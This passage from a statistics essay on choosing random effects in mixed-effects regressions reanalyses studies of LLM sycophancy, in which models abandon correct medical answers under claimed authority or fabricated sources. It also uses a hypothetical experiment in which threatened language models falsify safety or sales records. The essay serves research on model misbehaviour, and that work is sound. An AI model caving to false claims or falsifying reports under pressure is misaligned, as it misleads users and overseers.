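- grounding: whether the system prompt contains the correct answer

These make 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 conditions. With five language models and ten runs per combination, the experiment has 1.2 million trials. Of the 600,000 multi-turn trials, Ping and colleagues counted only the approximately 540,000 in which the first answer was correct. The false claim prevailed in 6.99% of these, compared with 2.53% of single-turn trials.

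They fitted separate regressions to the two kinds of trial, each with random intercepts for the question and the language model. The multi-turn results were:

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse vs layperson | 1.23 | 1.18 to 1.28 | 10.0 |
| Medical student vs layperson | 2.19 | 2.11 to 2.28 | 39.9 |
| Physician vs layperson | 2.62 | 2.53 to 2.73 | 49.7 |
| One fabricated source vs none | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.65 | −29.4 |
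| Several fabricated sources vs none | 0.49 | 0.47 to 0.50 | −43.6 |
| Correct answer absent vs present | 2.30 | 2.24 to 2.37 | 59.0 |

The intercepts varied widely. A question one standard deviation above average had about 16 times the odds of sycophancy of an average question, and a language model one standard deviation above average had 5.6 times the odds of an average model. These ratios correspond to standard deviations of about 2.77 for questions and 1.72 for models on the log-odds scale. A combined regression for both kinds of trial gave 2.90 and 1.45.

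Ping and colleagues conclude that the choice of questions matters more than the choice of language models, which is a fair warning to anyone who builds a benchmark from a few questions. But in their own study, which has 500 questions and five language models, sampling the language models adds about 40 times as much to the variance of the average log-odds (1.72²/5 = 0.59) as sampling the questions does (2.77²/500 = 0.015).

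The appendix that describes the regressions does not mention slopes, but the paper's limitations section states that there are no random slopes for role or evidence within language models, so that differences between language models in these effects are "absorbed rather than decomposed". "Absorbed" is too generous for a logistic regression, which has no residual variance to increase, so the differences can leave the standard errors almost unchanged. In a linear regression, they would at least increase the residual variance and therefore the standard errors.

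The reason given in the appendix for the random intercepts is that an ordinary logistic regression would underestimate the standard errors. Role and evidence vary within every question and language model, so the intercepts largely cancel when their levels are compared. For these two factors, the reasoning therefore applies mainly to random slopes.

Including every slope would have been difficult. Role has three coefficients, evidence two and grounding one. With the intercept, each language model would have seven random effects, which means estimating seven variances and 21 correlations from five language models.

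### Recalculating the effects from the five language models

Ping and colleagues do report the rate of sycophancy for each language model in each condition. A rough calculation from these rates, which is not in their paper, shows how much the missing slopes matter. Under multi-turn pressure, one fabricated source reduced GPT-OSS-120B's rate from 0.65% to 0.45%. In log-odds, that is a change from −5.03 to −5.40, or −0.37. The same subtraction for all five language models gives:

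| Language model | No source → one source | Change in log-odds | Layperson → physician | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65% → 0.45% | −0.37 | 0.33% → 0.50% | +0.42 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 4.54% → 1.57% | −1.09 | 0.87% → 5.08% | +1.81 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 14.76% → 4.56% | −1.29 | 7.35% → 8.53% | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.91% → 12.55% | +0.51 | 7.15% → 10.56% | +0.43 |
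| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 16.05% → 14.29% | −0.14 | 9.78% → 20.81% | +0.89 |

The average change for one source is −0.47, an odds ratio of 0.62, which is close to the published 0.63. But the five changes have a standard deviation of 0.73. If they are a random sample from a wider population of language models, the standard error of their average is 0.73/√5 = 0.33, about 20 times the published one. The t statistic is then −1.45 with four degrees of freedom (p = 0.22), and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.25 to 1.54, compared with the published 0.61 to 0.65.

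The same calculation for the other comparisons of role and evidence gives:

| Comparison | Published odds ratio | Published z | Recalculated odds ratio | t(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse vs layperson | 1.23 (1.18 to 1.28) | 10.0 | 1.30 (0.71 to 2.39) | 1.21 |
| Medical student vs layperson | 2.19 (2.11 to 2.28) | 39.9 | 1.75 (1.17 to 2.62) | 3.88 |
| Physician vs layperson | 2.62 (2.53 to 2.73) | 49.7 | 2.10 (0.93 to 4.71) | 2.54 |
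| One source vs none | 0.63 (0.61 to 0.65) | −29.4 | 0.62 (0.25 to 1.54) | −1.45 |
| Several sources vs none | 0.49 (0.47 to 0.50) | −43.6 | 0.48 (0.23 to 1.00) | −2.76 |

The calculation is approximate, partly because each rate pools 500 questions of very different difficulty, which pulls the odds ratios toward 1. With a standard deviation of 2.77 between questions, the formula for pooled coefficients implies that the changes in log-odds could be up to 1.9 times as large within a question. If all five changes grew by the same factor, the t statistics would stay the same, but the intervals for the log-odds would be wider.

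The average also weights all five models equally, whereas the published regression gives more weight to models that often give in, because their trials carry more information. GPT-OSS-120B, with a rate below 1%, provides only about 4% as much information about the effect of one source as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B. The close match between 0.62 and 0.63 is therefore partly a coincidence.

Chance variation between runs can't explain the differences between language models. Each rate comes from about 36,000 responses for the evidence comparisons and about 27,000 for the role comparisons. If the responses were independent, each change would have a standard error of about 0.15 or less. With 500 questions, variation in the effects across questions would add little to that error. The main weakness is that five language models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the t interval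 assumes that their effects follow a normal distribution.

The recalculation omits grounding because the pooled rates are not comparable. The first answer was correct in 96.6% of trials with the answer in the prompt but only 83.4% of trials without it, so the two pooled rates cover different mixes of questions.

### Which conclusions hold

A claim to be a physician increased sycophancy in all five language models, with odds ratios ranging from 1.2 for Mistral-Small-24B to 6.1 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. One fabricated source reduced sycophancy in four of the models but clearly increased it in Qwen2.5-72B. The published odds ratio of 0.63 is therefore a reasonable average for the five, but it gives the wrong direction for Qwen2.5-72B.

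*DEPART* (2026), a study of how seven language models perform across 54 human languages, includes a random slope to deal with this problem. Splitting words into more pieces was expected to hurt some models more than others, and the study found that a single pooled coefficient averaged opposing effects toward zero.

The data don't establish that one fabricated source reduces sycophancy in language models in general. The average depends heavily on which language models Ping and colleagues included. The odds ratio would be 0.49 without Qwen2.5-72B and 0.76 without Mistral-Small-24B. The evidence that several sources reduce sycophancy is stronger but borderline. The physician effect has the same direction in all five language models, so it probably extends to many others, but its average size is very uncertain.

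The recalculation also changes which role has the strongest evidence. The physician effect has a larger published z value than the medical student effect, but the medical student effect varies less across language models and is the only one of the five comparisons whose recalculated interval excludes 1. The evidence for it is still moderate, since its p-value of 0.018 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons.

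The paper claims that fabricated evidence increases sycophancy in single-turn trials and reduces it in multi-turn trials, and the combined regression tests this with an interaction. For evidence from several sources, the odds ratio relative to no evidence is 3.86 times as high in single-turn trials as in multi-turn trials (z = 46.4). The pooled rates give a factor of 2.5 (interval 1.4 to 4.5), and the difference has the same direction in all five language models. This comparison is rougher than the others because pooling affects the two kinds of trial differently, but it suggests that the timing of the challenge changes the effect of the evidence in other language models too.

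However, an effect can change without reversing. In only two models, Mistral-Small-24B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, having several sources clearly raised the single-turn rate and lowered the multi-turn rate. In Qwen2.5-72B, the multi-turn rate barely changed, from 7.91% to 7.90%. In Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the rate fell in both kinds of trial, and in GPT-OSS-120B, it fell in multi-turn trials and hardly changed in single-turn ones.

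All these conclusions about other language models treat the five models as a random sample, which is open to dispute. But the published intervals are not a cautious alternative, because they describe the uncertainty for other language models only if the effects are the same in all of them, and the reported rates contradict that.

### Authority and social pressure in multimodal language models

*Talked Out of the Truth* has a similar gap, although its regression treats the language model as a fixed effect. The formula is

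```
outcome ~ model*turn + dataset*turn + condition*turn + (1|item)
```

where "condition" is the kind of pressure and "item" the question. Each language model can respond differently to multi-turn pressure, but there is no term that lets the effect of a kind of pressure differ by language model.

The paper reports that two kinds of pressure swap places. In single-turn trials, a user who claims expertise ("authority") causes more sycophantic reasoning than one who says that everyone agrees ("social"), with an odds ratio of 1.47. In multi-turn trials the odds ratio is 0.49, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.69. The rates for individual language models are less consistent:

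| Language model | Single-turn: authority | Single-turn: social | Multi-turn: authority | Multi-turn: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.4% | 39.8% | 46.2% | 45.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 54.4% | 42.5% | 43.5% | 56.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 18.2% | 15.3% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 66.8% | 69.2% | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 39.3% | 40.0% | 1.0% | 14.5% |

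Only Claude-Sonnet-4.6 shows the full reversal. The paper notes that two language models depart from the single-turn order, but its test does not allow for this. Treating the five multi-turn differences as a sample, as in the medical study, again gives an average odds ratio of 0.49, but the interval runs from 0.11 to 2.2. Grok-4.2-Reasoning accounts for much of that width. In all five language models, though, the rate for social pressure rises relative to the rate for authority when the pressure comes in a second turn.

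### Differences between wordings

Neither main regression includes a random effect for the wording of the manipulated factor. Ping and colleagues represent each role with a single phrase, "I read online that" for the layperson and "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that" for the physician. The physician's phrase is also more assertive, so the data can't show how much of the effect is due to the role.

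*Talked Out of the Truth* measured variation between wordings in a follow-up with four wordings of each kind of pressure. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.94 between kinds of pressure and 0.45 between wordings of the same kind. The four wordings of social pressure produced sycophantic answers in 25.5% to 43.1% of trials. If wordings varied as much in the medical study, a comparison of two roles with one phrase each would have a standard error of at least 0.45 × √2 = 0.64 from the wording alone. The published physician effect is 0.96 on the same scale.

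In single-turn trials in the main experiment, a user who "believes" the wrong answer caused significantly more sycophantic reasoning than one who is "absolutely convinced" of it (odds ratio 1.78, interval 1.41 to 2.24). The order reversed in the follow-up, where the rates averaged over the four wordings were 29.9% for belief and 33.8% for conviction. The paper concludes that the data do not distinguish the two effects.

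## The case for the maximal structure

The published intervals for medical sycophancy were too narrow to generalize to other language models because the regression had no random slopes for role or evidence. In 2013, Barr and colleagues warned psycholinguists about the same omission. They argued that an analyst testing a hypothesis fixed in advance should include every random intercept, slope and correlation that the experimental design allows. They called this the maximal random-effects structure.

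### The argument from analysis of variance

The argument starts from the method that psychologists used before mixed-effects regression. Analysis of variance divides the variation between conditions by an error term, which measures how much variation to expect by chance. When every participant takes part in both conditions, the standard test is

F1 = MS(treatment) / MS(treatment × participant),

where MS stands for mean square, a measure of variation. The numerator increases with the average difference between the conditions. The denominator increases with the amount by which that difference varies from one participant to the next, so a treatment that helps some participants and harms others will rarely pass. In the threat experiment, the same test would compare the average effect of the threat with the spread of six separate effects, one for each language model.

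For decades, psychologists used this denominator and so assumed that participants differ in their response to a treatment. A random slope for participants makes the same assumption in a regression, and Barr and colleagues saw no reason to drop it just because the software had changed. They knew of no clear analysis-of-variance equivalent of a regression with crossed random intercepts and no slopes.

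Such regressions were nonetheless common. Barr and colleagues surveyed 150 articles in the *Journal of Memory and Language* and found 20 that used mixed-effects regression. Of these, six had only random intercepts and offered no justification, six did not describe their random effects, and three had the maximal structure.

Leaving out the slopes matters because slopes, unlike intercepts, can create a difference between the two versions of a scenario. Suppose a threat encourages false reports in half of all language models and discourages them equally in the other half. A sample of six might include five of the first kind, and the threat would then appear to increase false reports on average. An analyst who leaves out the slopes will get too many false positives (Type I errors).

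### Which slopes a design allows

Barr and colleagues' rule depends on how each factor varies within the sampled units, here the scenarios and the language models. If a unit appears at more than one level of a factor, with several observations at each level, the factor needs a random slope for that unit. If every unit appears at only one level, a random intercept is enough, and a slope can't be estimated from any data.

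To apply the rule to more than one factor, suppose that three of the six language models in the threat experiment are frontier systems and three are small ones. Suppose also that ten of the scenarios concern safety records and the other ten concern sales. The experiment then has three factors:

| Factor | Within each scenario | Within each language model | Random slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Varies | Varies | By scenario and by language model |
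| Capability tier | Varies | Constant | By scenario only |
| Scenario family | Constant | Varies | By language model only |

Language model C belongs to one tier, so there is no such thing as its response to a change of tier. But both tiers work through the inspection log, which may tempt small language models much more than frontier ones. Scenarios therefore need a slope for tier. The same reasoning gives language models a slope for scenario family, because one of them may falsify safety records readily and sales figures hardly ever. In lme4, the random and fixed effects are

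```
false_report ~ threat + tier + family
   + (1 + threat + tier | scenario)
   + (1 + threat + family | language_model)
```

A textbook chapter, psyTeachR's *Linear mixed-effects models with crossed random factors*, recommends checking each factor by counting rows. The command `count(runs, language_model, tier)` would return six rows, one per language model, so tier is constant within language models. The command `count(runs, scenario, tier)` would return 40 rows with 300 runs each, so tier varies within scenarios. The chapter also warns that the maximal structure includes only the random effects the design justifies, which may be fewer than the formula could hold. Here, `tier` should not be added to the language model term, because each language model has only one tier and therefore no tier slope to estimate.

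For a factor that is constant within a unit, the random intercepts provide the error term. With three language models in each tier and an intercept standard deviation of 1.0, the difference between the tiers when there is no threat has a standard error of at least √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.82. The odds of a false report would have to differ almost fivefold between the tiers to reach significance, however many runs the team collected. The same design measures the effect of the threat much more precisely because it compares each language model's behavior with and without the threat.

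Under Barr and colleagues' rule, the regression also needs an intercept and a slope for each pairing of a scenario with a language model, because the threat experiment has repeated runs in every cell. Leaving these out would do little harm as long as the regression has the other slopes.

The rule covers factors that the analyst wants to test. For control variables, Barr and colleagues proposed as a working assumption that slopes are unnecessary unless the control interacts with a factor of interest. They based this on a few informal simulations and called for more research. Including slopes for controls as well can make the model very large. In a reading study they cite, which had eight predictors, slopes and correlations for participants and items would have required 72 parameters.

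### What the simulations found

Barr and colleagues tested their argument on simulated data, where the true effect is known. Each simulated experiment had 24 participants, 12 or 24 items, one numerical response for each pairing of participant and item, and one factor with two levels. The factor always varied within participants, and in half of the simulations it also varied within items, as the threat does within scenarios. For each dataset, they drew new variances for the intercepts, slopes and noise from a range of 0 to 3. The true average effect was 0 in the tests of Type I error and 0.8 in the tests of power. They simulated 100,000 datasets for each combination of design, number of items and true effect.

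When the factor varied within items, the results at the 5% level were as follows. The regressions use likelihood ratio tests.

| Analysis | Type I error, 12 items | Type I error, 24 items | Power, 24 items | Corrected power, 24 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal regression | 5.9% | 5.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% |
| Maximal without correlations | 5.9% | 5.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Intercepts only | 44.0% | 49.8% | 93.5% | 53.1% |
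| F1 alone | 17.6% | 13.9% | 72.4% | 50.6% |
| F1 and F2 both significant | 5.7% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 57.8% |
| min F′ | 2.7% | 3.1% | 51.2% | 51.2% |

The intercept-only regression found a nonexistent effect in almost half of the experiments. It did worse than F1 alone, which ignores differences between items. Its power of 93.5% is misleading, since a test that so often finds nonexistent effects will also find most real ones. The last column gives power corrected for this, with the significance threshold tightened until the Type I error rate is 5%. With this correction, the intercept-only regression detected fewer real effects than the maximal one.

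A rough calculation with every variance set to 1.5, the middle of its range, shows where the 49.8% comes from. With 24 participants and 24 items, the variation in slopes and the noise give the estimated effect a true standard error of 0.37. In the intercept-only regression, the variation in slopes is treated as extra noise that averages out over 576 responses, so the estimated standard error is only about 0.13. Any estimate beyond ±0.25 is then significant, and about 51% of experiments without an average effect produce one. The same calculation for 12 items gives 45%.

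In the threat experiment, the true standard error is about 0.31, but an intercept-only regression reports 0.05. If the threat had no average effect, that regression would still give a significant result about 77% of the time. The figure would be about 40% with five runs per cell and about 15% with one. Collecting more runs makes a false positive more likely because it shrinks the reported standard error but hardly changes the true one.

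When each item belonged to only one condition, the intercept-only regression had a lower Type I error rate, 11.1% with 24 items, compared with 5.8% for the maximal regression. Its item intercepts accounted for differences between the items in the two conditions, so it lacked only the participants' slopes. A comparison of capability tiers has the same design, with language models in place of items. An intercept-only regression is therefore less misleading about differences between tiers than about the effect of a threat.

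Barr and colleagues also tested procedures that use the data to choose which slopes to include. Forward selection starts with intercepts and adds a slope if it significantly improves the fit, while backward selection starts with the maximal structure and removes slopes that don't. The overall Type I error rate stayed close to 5% with backward selection, and with forward selection that considered both slopes at each step. Forward selection in a fixed order did poorly, especially with 12 items, because it stopped when the first slope was not significant and never tested the second. Even the better procedures made extra Type I errors when the slope variance was small but above zero, and they gained very little power over the maximal regression.

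They object to data-driven selection because researchers design experiments to detect average effects, so a nonsignificant test of slope variance may just mean that there were too few groups. This objection is weaker for an experiment with many runs. In the threat experiment, each language model has 1,000 runs per version, so the sampling error in its estimated response to the threat is only about 0.11 on the log-odds scale. Almost any selection procedure would therefore keep slopes with a standard deviation of 0.6.

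The maximal structure is least favorable when every unit responds to the treatment in the same way. Barr and colleagues also simulated this case by setting all the slope variances to zero. When the factor varied within items, the maximal regression lost a little power relative to the intercept-only one, and the loss shrank with more items. It still had more power than min F′ or the requirement that F1 and F2 both be significant. The main dispute with *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) is whether the loss is always this small.

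### Barr's correction for interactions

The 2013 paper also recommended a random slope for an interaction only if all the factors involved vary within the unit. Barr (2013), a coauthor of that paper, soon revised this advice in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, calling it technically correct but inadequate.

Suppose the team asks whether the threat has a stronger effect on frontier language models than on small ones. Barr's revised rule is to include a random slope for the highest-order combination of within-unit factors in the interaction. Scenarios get a threat × tier slope because both factors vary within each scenario. Tier is constant within each language model, so language models get a slope for the threat alone. A reader of the original advice might give language models only an intercept, since they can't have a slope for the interaction.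 An intercept is not enough because language models differ in their response to the threat, and the three most responsive ones may happen to be in the same tier.

With the invented values from the threat experiment, variation in slopes between language models alone gives the difference between tiers a standard error of √(0.6²/3 + 0.6²/3) = 0.49. Noise between runs contributes only about 0.09, roughly the standard error an intercept-only regression would give.

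Barr's simulations had 24 units and no true interaction. Regressions that omitted the critical slope had a Type I error rate of 17.0% with four observations per unit and condition, 26.7% with eight and 39.5% with 16. The maximal regression's rate stayed at about 6%.

A second set of simulations added another within-unit factor. In the threat experiment, the equivalent question would be whether the combined effect of a threat and a user's claimed expertise depends on capability tier. With 16 observations per unit and condition, a regression that lacked only the slope for the combination of the two within-unit factors had a Type I error rate of 24.1%, compared with 19.7% for a regression with no slopes. A regression that included that slope but omitted the slopes for the two individual factors had a rate of 6.3%. The number of slopes is therefore a poor guide to whether a regression is safe,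 because a nearly maximal structure may lack the one slope required for the test.

### What to drop first

Barr and colleagues expected that maximal regressions would often fail to converge, and they advised against going straight back to random intercepts alone. They recommended first checking for mistakes in the data or the formula, centering the predictors and allowing the algorithm more iterations. They also suggested looking for units with very few observations in some conditions, since removing those units may be better than removing an important slope. Excluding a language model needs care, however, because it changes the population to which the result applies.

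If the regression still fails, researchers should drop the correlations first and keep the slope for the factor under test. In the simulations, the maximal regression performed almost exactly the same without correlations. Dropping the intercepts for units that appear in both conditions also worked reasonably well, with a Type I error rate of 5.5% and a corrected power of 57.9% for 24 items, because those intercepts, though often large, cancel out of the comparison. For either simplification, Barr and colleagues generally prefer to code the factor as −0.5 and 0.5.

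An experiment with several factors of interest may need a separate regression for each. To test the threat, the team would keep all the fixed effects but include random slopes only for the threat, then do the same for the next factor. As a last resort, Barr and colleagues allow forward selection that considers all the remaining random terms at each step and uses a lenient threshold, such as 0.20. Another option is to fit two regressions without crossed random effects, one with slopes for participants and one with slopes for items. They do not settle which of these options is best.

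PsyTeachR's shorter sequence first removes the correlations, then any slopes whose estimated variance is zero or close to it. The second step is a form of data-driven selection, which the same chapter advises against in confirmatory work. This step is also riskier with six language models than with dozens of participants, because a variance estimated from so few groups can be zero by chance.

Barr and colleagues want analysts who remove any part of the maximal structure to state the resulting assumption in the paper in ordinary language. A team that drops the language model slope should write that it assumes the threat has the same effect on every language model. Readers can judge that sentence more easily than a statement that the slope "did not improve model fit".

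### Yes-no outcomes and a handful of language models

All these simulations used numerical responses and at least 24 participants or other units. Barr and colleagues thought their reasoning applied equally to yes-no outcomes, because the design determines which observations depend on one another. But they expected those regressions to be harder to fit, because a yes-no response carries less information than a response time, the algorithms were less developed, and rates near 0% or 100% make the log-odds hard to estimate.

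Medical statisticians have since tested the rule on yes-no outcomes with few groups. Hyun, Idu and colleagues (2026), in *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects*, simulated trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment to test whether it works differently in two groups of patients, such as men and women. The design matches the question about threat and capability tier, with clinics in place of language models. Treatment is constant within a clinic, as tier is within a language model, while sex varies within a clinic, as the threat does within a language model. The difference between the two patient groups varied across clinics with a standard deviation of about 0.6 on the log-odds scale, the same as that of the language model slopes in the threat experiment.

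With 12 clinics of 100 patients each and no true interaction, the intercept-only regression had a Type I error rate of 13.8%, and the maximal regression 6.0%. With clinics of unequal size, the rates were 21.0% and 6.8%. Hyun and colleagues tried several small-sample corrections and reported the one that performed best, so the rates for the maximal regression are somewhat optimistic. About a fifth of the maximal fits were singular. Dropping the random slope whenever this happened raised the error rate for unequal clinics from 6.8% to 14.4%, which supports the advice not to fall back on random intercepts alone.

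The choice of random effects also changed the result of a real trial. A study of nurse-led care for opioid addiction in twelve American clinics counted each patient's days of acute care. With only a random intercept for the clinic, the treatment appeared to work differently in men and women (p = 0.01). After Hyun and colleagues added a random slope for sex, the standard error of the difference rose from 0.04 to 0.45 and the p-value to 0.64. In a language model study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a fuller random-effects structure also raised one standard error from 0.143 to 0.217.

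Six language models are only half as many groups as the 12 clinics, and the right slopes do not fully solve the problem of having so few. The Wald test in lme4 compares the estimate with a normal distribution, as if the slope variances were known exactly. The Satterthwaite approximation allows for uncertainty in those variances and gives the test of the threat about 11 degrees of freedom. On that basis, the Wald test would produce false positives about 8% of the time instead of 5%. That rate is far below the 77% for the intercept-only regression, and the analyst can reduce it by using a t distribution.

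Evidence from ecology also supports the maximal structure. In *Fixed or random?*, Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022) simulated numerical outcomes to study the effect of temperature on plants from two to eight mountains. When the effect differed between mountains, including a random slope helped avoid overconfident results, as long as the analyst switched to fixed effects after a singular fit.

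The correlations are harder to justify with only six language models. Even if the team knew each model's intercept and slope exactly, the estimated correlation between intercepts and slopes would have a standard error of about 0.4. Removing the correlations made almost no difference in Barr and colleagues' simulations, so the team loses very little by omitting them from the start.

Barr and colleagues limited their recommendation to confirmatory tests and did not object to data-driven methods in exploratory work. Many misbehavior experiments vary a dozen features of a prompt to see which ones matter, and a maximal structure for all of them would be impossible to estimate. The recommendation applies when researchers pick out one feature and present its p-value as evidence about language models in general. The analysis then needs random slopes for that feature. For the remaining terms, Barr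 and colleagues allowed that data-driven selection might be easier to justify with categorical outcomes than with the numerical ones they simulated.

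## The case for a parsimonious structure

After Barr and colleagues published their advice in 2013, users of lme4 reported more and more regressions that failed to converge. In *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015), Bates, Kliegl and colleagues blame the advice, because the maximal structure is often too complex for the dataset. They recommend a parsimonious structure, which keeps only the random terms that the data support. Two of the four researchers, Douglas Bates and Harald Baayen, had helped to introduce crossed random effects to psycholinguistics in 2008.

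### Why fits fail

According to Bates and colleagues, a regression usually fails to converge because it is too complex for the data, not because of the fitting algorithm, and a Bayesian fit with vague priors runs into the same problem.

Simulations by Park, Cardwell and Yu (2020), in *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models*, support this diagnosis. Their experiments had 24 participants, 24 items and up to three two-level factors. With three factors, the maximal regression failed to converge in 4.5% of datasets that contained all the slopes and correlations, and in 95.4% of datasets that contained only random intercepts. The software, the regression and the amount of data were the same, so the failures came from trying to estimate variation that was not there. With one factor, the failure rate on intercept-only data was 0.8%. This may be why Barr and colleagues,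 who simulated one factor, rarely saw convergence failures.

A regression can also converge and still be overparameterized, with more parameters than the data can determine. With one random intercept and one random slope, the fit is then visibly singular, but with three or more random effects the problem may be hidden. Suppose that three random effects have equal variances and that each pair has a correlation of −0.5. These numbers look ordinary, but they are possible only if the three deviations always sum to zero. Any two deviations therefore determine the third, so the data support only two random effects.

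Such estimates can mislead. Bates and colleagues give an example from a 2011 paper on visual attention by one of them, Reinhold Kliegl, and his team. An overparameterized regression led the team to overstate the evidence that two effects were correlated across participants. A later experiment found the correlation again, using a regression that the data could support.

### Counting the parameters

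A grouping factor with n random effects has n variances and n(n − 1)/2 correlations, or n(n + 1)/2 parameters in total. In an experiment that combines several factors and tests all their interactions, n is the number of conditions.

| Design | Random effects per grouping factor | Variances and correlations per grouping factor |
|---|---|---|
| One two-level factor, such as the threat | 2 | 3 |
| Two two-level factors and their interaction | 4 | 10 |
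| Three two-level factors and all interactions | 8 | 36 |
| Twelve factors with 41 coefficients, no interactions | 42 | 903 |

The last row describes a real misbehavior study, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), which varied 12 factors in the prompt and setting across 11 environments and 23 language models. A factor with k values needs k − 1 coefficients, and some of the factors have eight values, so the 12 factors need 41 coefficients in total. With the intercept, each environment would have 42 random effects. A maximal regression would have to estimate 42 variances and 861 correlations for the environments, and another 903 parameters for the language models.

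Järviniemi and colleagues did not attempt this, and no number of runs would have made it possible. Even if they had known all 42 deviations exactly for each of the 11 environments, they would have had only 462 numbers from which to estimate 903 parameters. The study already has more than 600,000 runs, but it would need more environments to estimate them all.

The maximal structure does not account for this limit. Bolker (2024), in *choosing random effects terms in mixed models*, defines the maximal structure as all the random terms that an analyst could estimate from the same design with arbitrarily many groups and observations. Bates and colleagues want the structure to depend on the actual sample as well as the design.

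### The reduction procedure

Bates and colleagues use principal components analysis to find out how many random effects a dataset supports. Each scenario is a point whose coordinates are its random effects. The analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. If the points don't vary in one of these directions, the regression has more random effects than it needs.

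In the threat experiment, the scenario intercepts and slopes have standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.8 and a correlation of −0.3. The first principal component contains 74% of the variance and the second 26%, so both random effects are necessary. If the correlation were −1, all the points would lie on a line and the second component would contain no variance. In the example with three correlations of −0.5, two components contain half of the variance each and the third contains none, so one of the three effects is redundant. In the 12-factor study, the 11 environments can differ from their average in at most ten independent directions, so at least 32 of the 42 components would contain no variance.

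The full procedure has five steps:

1. Fit the maximal structure and count the components that together account for 100% of the variance.
2. If there are fewer components than random effects, remove variances until the numbers match, starting with the highest-order interactions.
3. Set the correlations to zero and use a likelihood ratio test to check whether the fit becomes significantly worse.
4. Remove the remaining variances one at a time, and put back any whose removal makes the fit significantly worse.
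5. Restore the correlations between the surviving terms if they significantly improve the fit.

If the maximal regression does not converge, the analyst starts from the version without correlations. Bates and colleagues say that there are other ways to proceed and that no fixed procedure replaces judgment about a particular dataset.

The procedure assumes that the researcher's hypotheses concern average effects. Someone who predicts a correlation, for example that the threat has less effect in scenarios where false reports are already common, should keep that correlation and the variances it involves. Bates and colleagues also stress that removing a term means only that the data contain no good evidence of a variance above zero, not that the variance is zero.

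### From 72 parameters to four

Their main example is a 2007 experiment by Kronmüller and Barr, which Barr and colleagues had analyzed with the maximal structure. Fifty-six participants followed spoken instructions to select objects on a screen, across 32 items. The experiment varied three factors: whether the instructions kept or broke an earlier way of referring to the object, whether the speaker was the same as before or new, and whether participants were holding six digits in memory. All three factors varied within participants and within items, so the maximal structure had eight random effects and 36 parameters for participants, and the same for items.

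The maximal regression had eight random effects for participants and eight for items. It converged after 39,004 iterations, with no variance close to zero and no correlation close to 1 or −1. But four components accounted for all the variance between participants, and five for all the variance between items.

Bates and colleagues then removed all the correlations. The data still supported only 12 of the 16 variances, so they dropped four that were zero or nearly zero. Using likelihood ratio tests, they removed nine more without a significant loss of fit (χ² = 11.1 with nine degrees of freedom, p = 0.27). The three remaining variances were for the participant intercepts, the item intercepts, and the item slope for breaking the precedent. Adding a correlation between the two item terms, estimated at −0.69, improved the fit significantly (χ² = 16.3 with one degree of freedom). The final structure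 had four parameters instead of 72.

The shorter regression led to the same conclusions about average effects. Load, speaker and precedent each had a significant effect on response times, and none of the interactions was significant. Bates and colleagues found the same agreement in three more experiments that Barr and colleagues had analyzed. They take this as evidence that a maximal structure is unnecessary for testing average effects. The agreement could equally reassure someone who prefers the maximal structure, since its superfluous terms did not visibly affect the tests. The clearer benefit of the shorter regression is that its variances and correlations can be interpreted.

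The procedure sometimes keeps more than random intercepts. In the later experiment on visual attention, the maximal structure had eight variances and 28 correlations. The procedure kept six variances and three of the 15 correlations between them. Even in the first example, one slope was too large to remove.

Bates and colleagues also criticize the simulations by Barr and colleagues as unrepresentative. The simulated effect was unusually large, and the correlations between random effects ranged from −0.8 to 0.8, although correlations that strong are more often a symptom of overparameterization. Neither point accounts for the main result, because effect size affects power but not Type I error, and removing the correlations hardly changed the results. The false positives came from variation in the slopes, so it matters more whether real slopes vary as much as the simulated ones.

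### The cost of unnecessary slopes

In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, the same four researchers and Hannes Matuschek then measured how much power the maximal structure loses. They simulated a response-time experiment in which 50 participants saw 20 items in two conditions, giving 2,000 responses. The average response took 2,000 milliseconds, and the true difference between conditions was either zero or 25 milliseconds. The standard deviation was 100 milliseconds for both participant and item intercepts, and 300 milliseconds for the noise.

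They first made the effect identical for all participants and items, which is the worst case for the maximal structure. The results from 10,000 simulated experiments were:

| Structure | Type I error | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal | 3.0% | 36.4% |
| All slopes, no correlations | 3.3% | 37.7% |
| Slope for participants only | 4.2% | 42.7% |
| Slope for items only | 4.0% | 40.3% |
| Intercepts only | 5.1% | 45.5% |

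The maximal regression missed a fifth of the effects that the intercept-only regression found, because an estimated variance cannot be negative. When the true slope variance is zero, chance still makes the estimate positive in some datasets, which widens the standard error, and no negative estimates balance the positive ones.

Most of the lost power comes from a test that is stricter than it should be. In this design, noise alone gives the 25-millisecond effect a standard error of about 13.4 milliseconds. A test with that standard error has about 46% power at the 5% level and 38% at the 3% level, and the second figure is close to the maximal regression's 36.4%. Researchers can't recover the power by loosening their threshold, because they don't know the true error rate with real data. Matuschek and his coauthors argue that anyone who wants a stricter test should openly choose a stricter threshold.

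They then increased the standard deviation of the slopes gradually from 0 to 120 milliseconds and compared the maximal regression with one chosen by backward selection based on likelihood ratio tests. Up to a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds, the maximal regression had a Type I error rate below 5% and the selected one had more power. At larger standard deviations, backward selection chose the maximal structure increasingly often. The selected regression's Type I error rate was somewhat above 5%, but not much higher than the maximal regression's highest rate.

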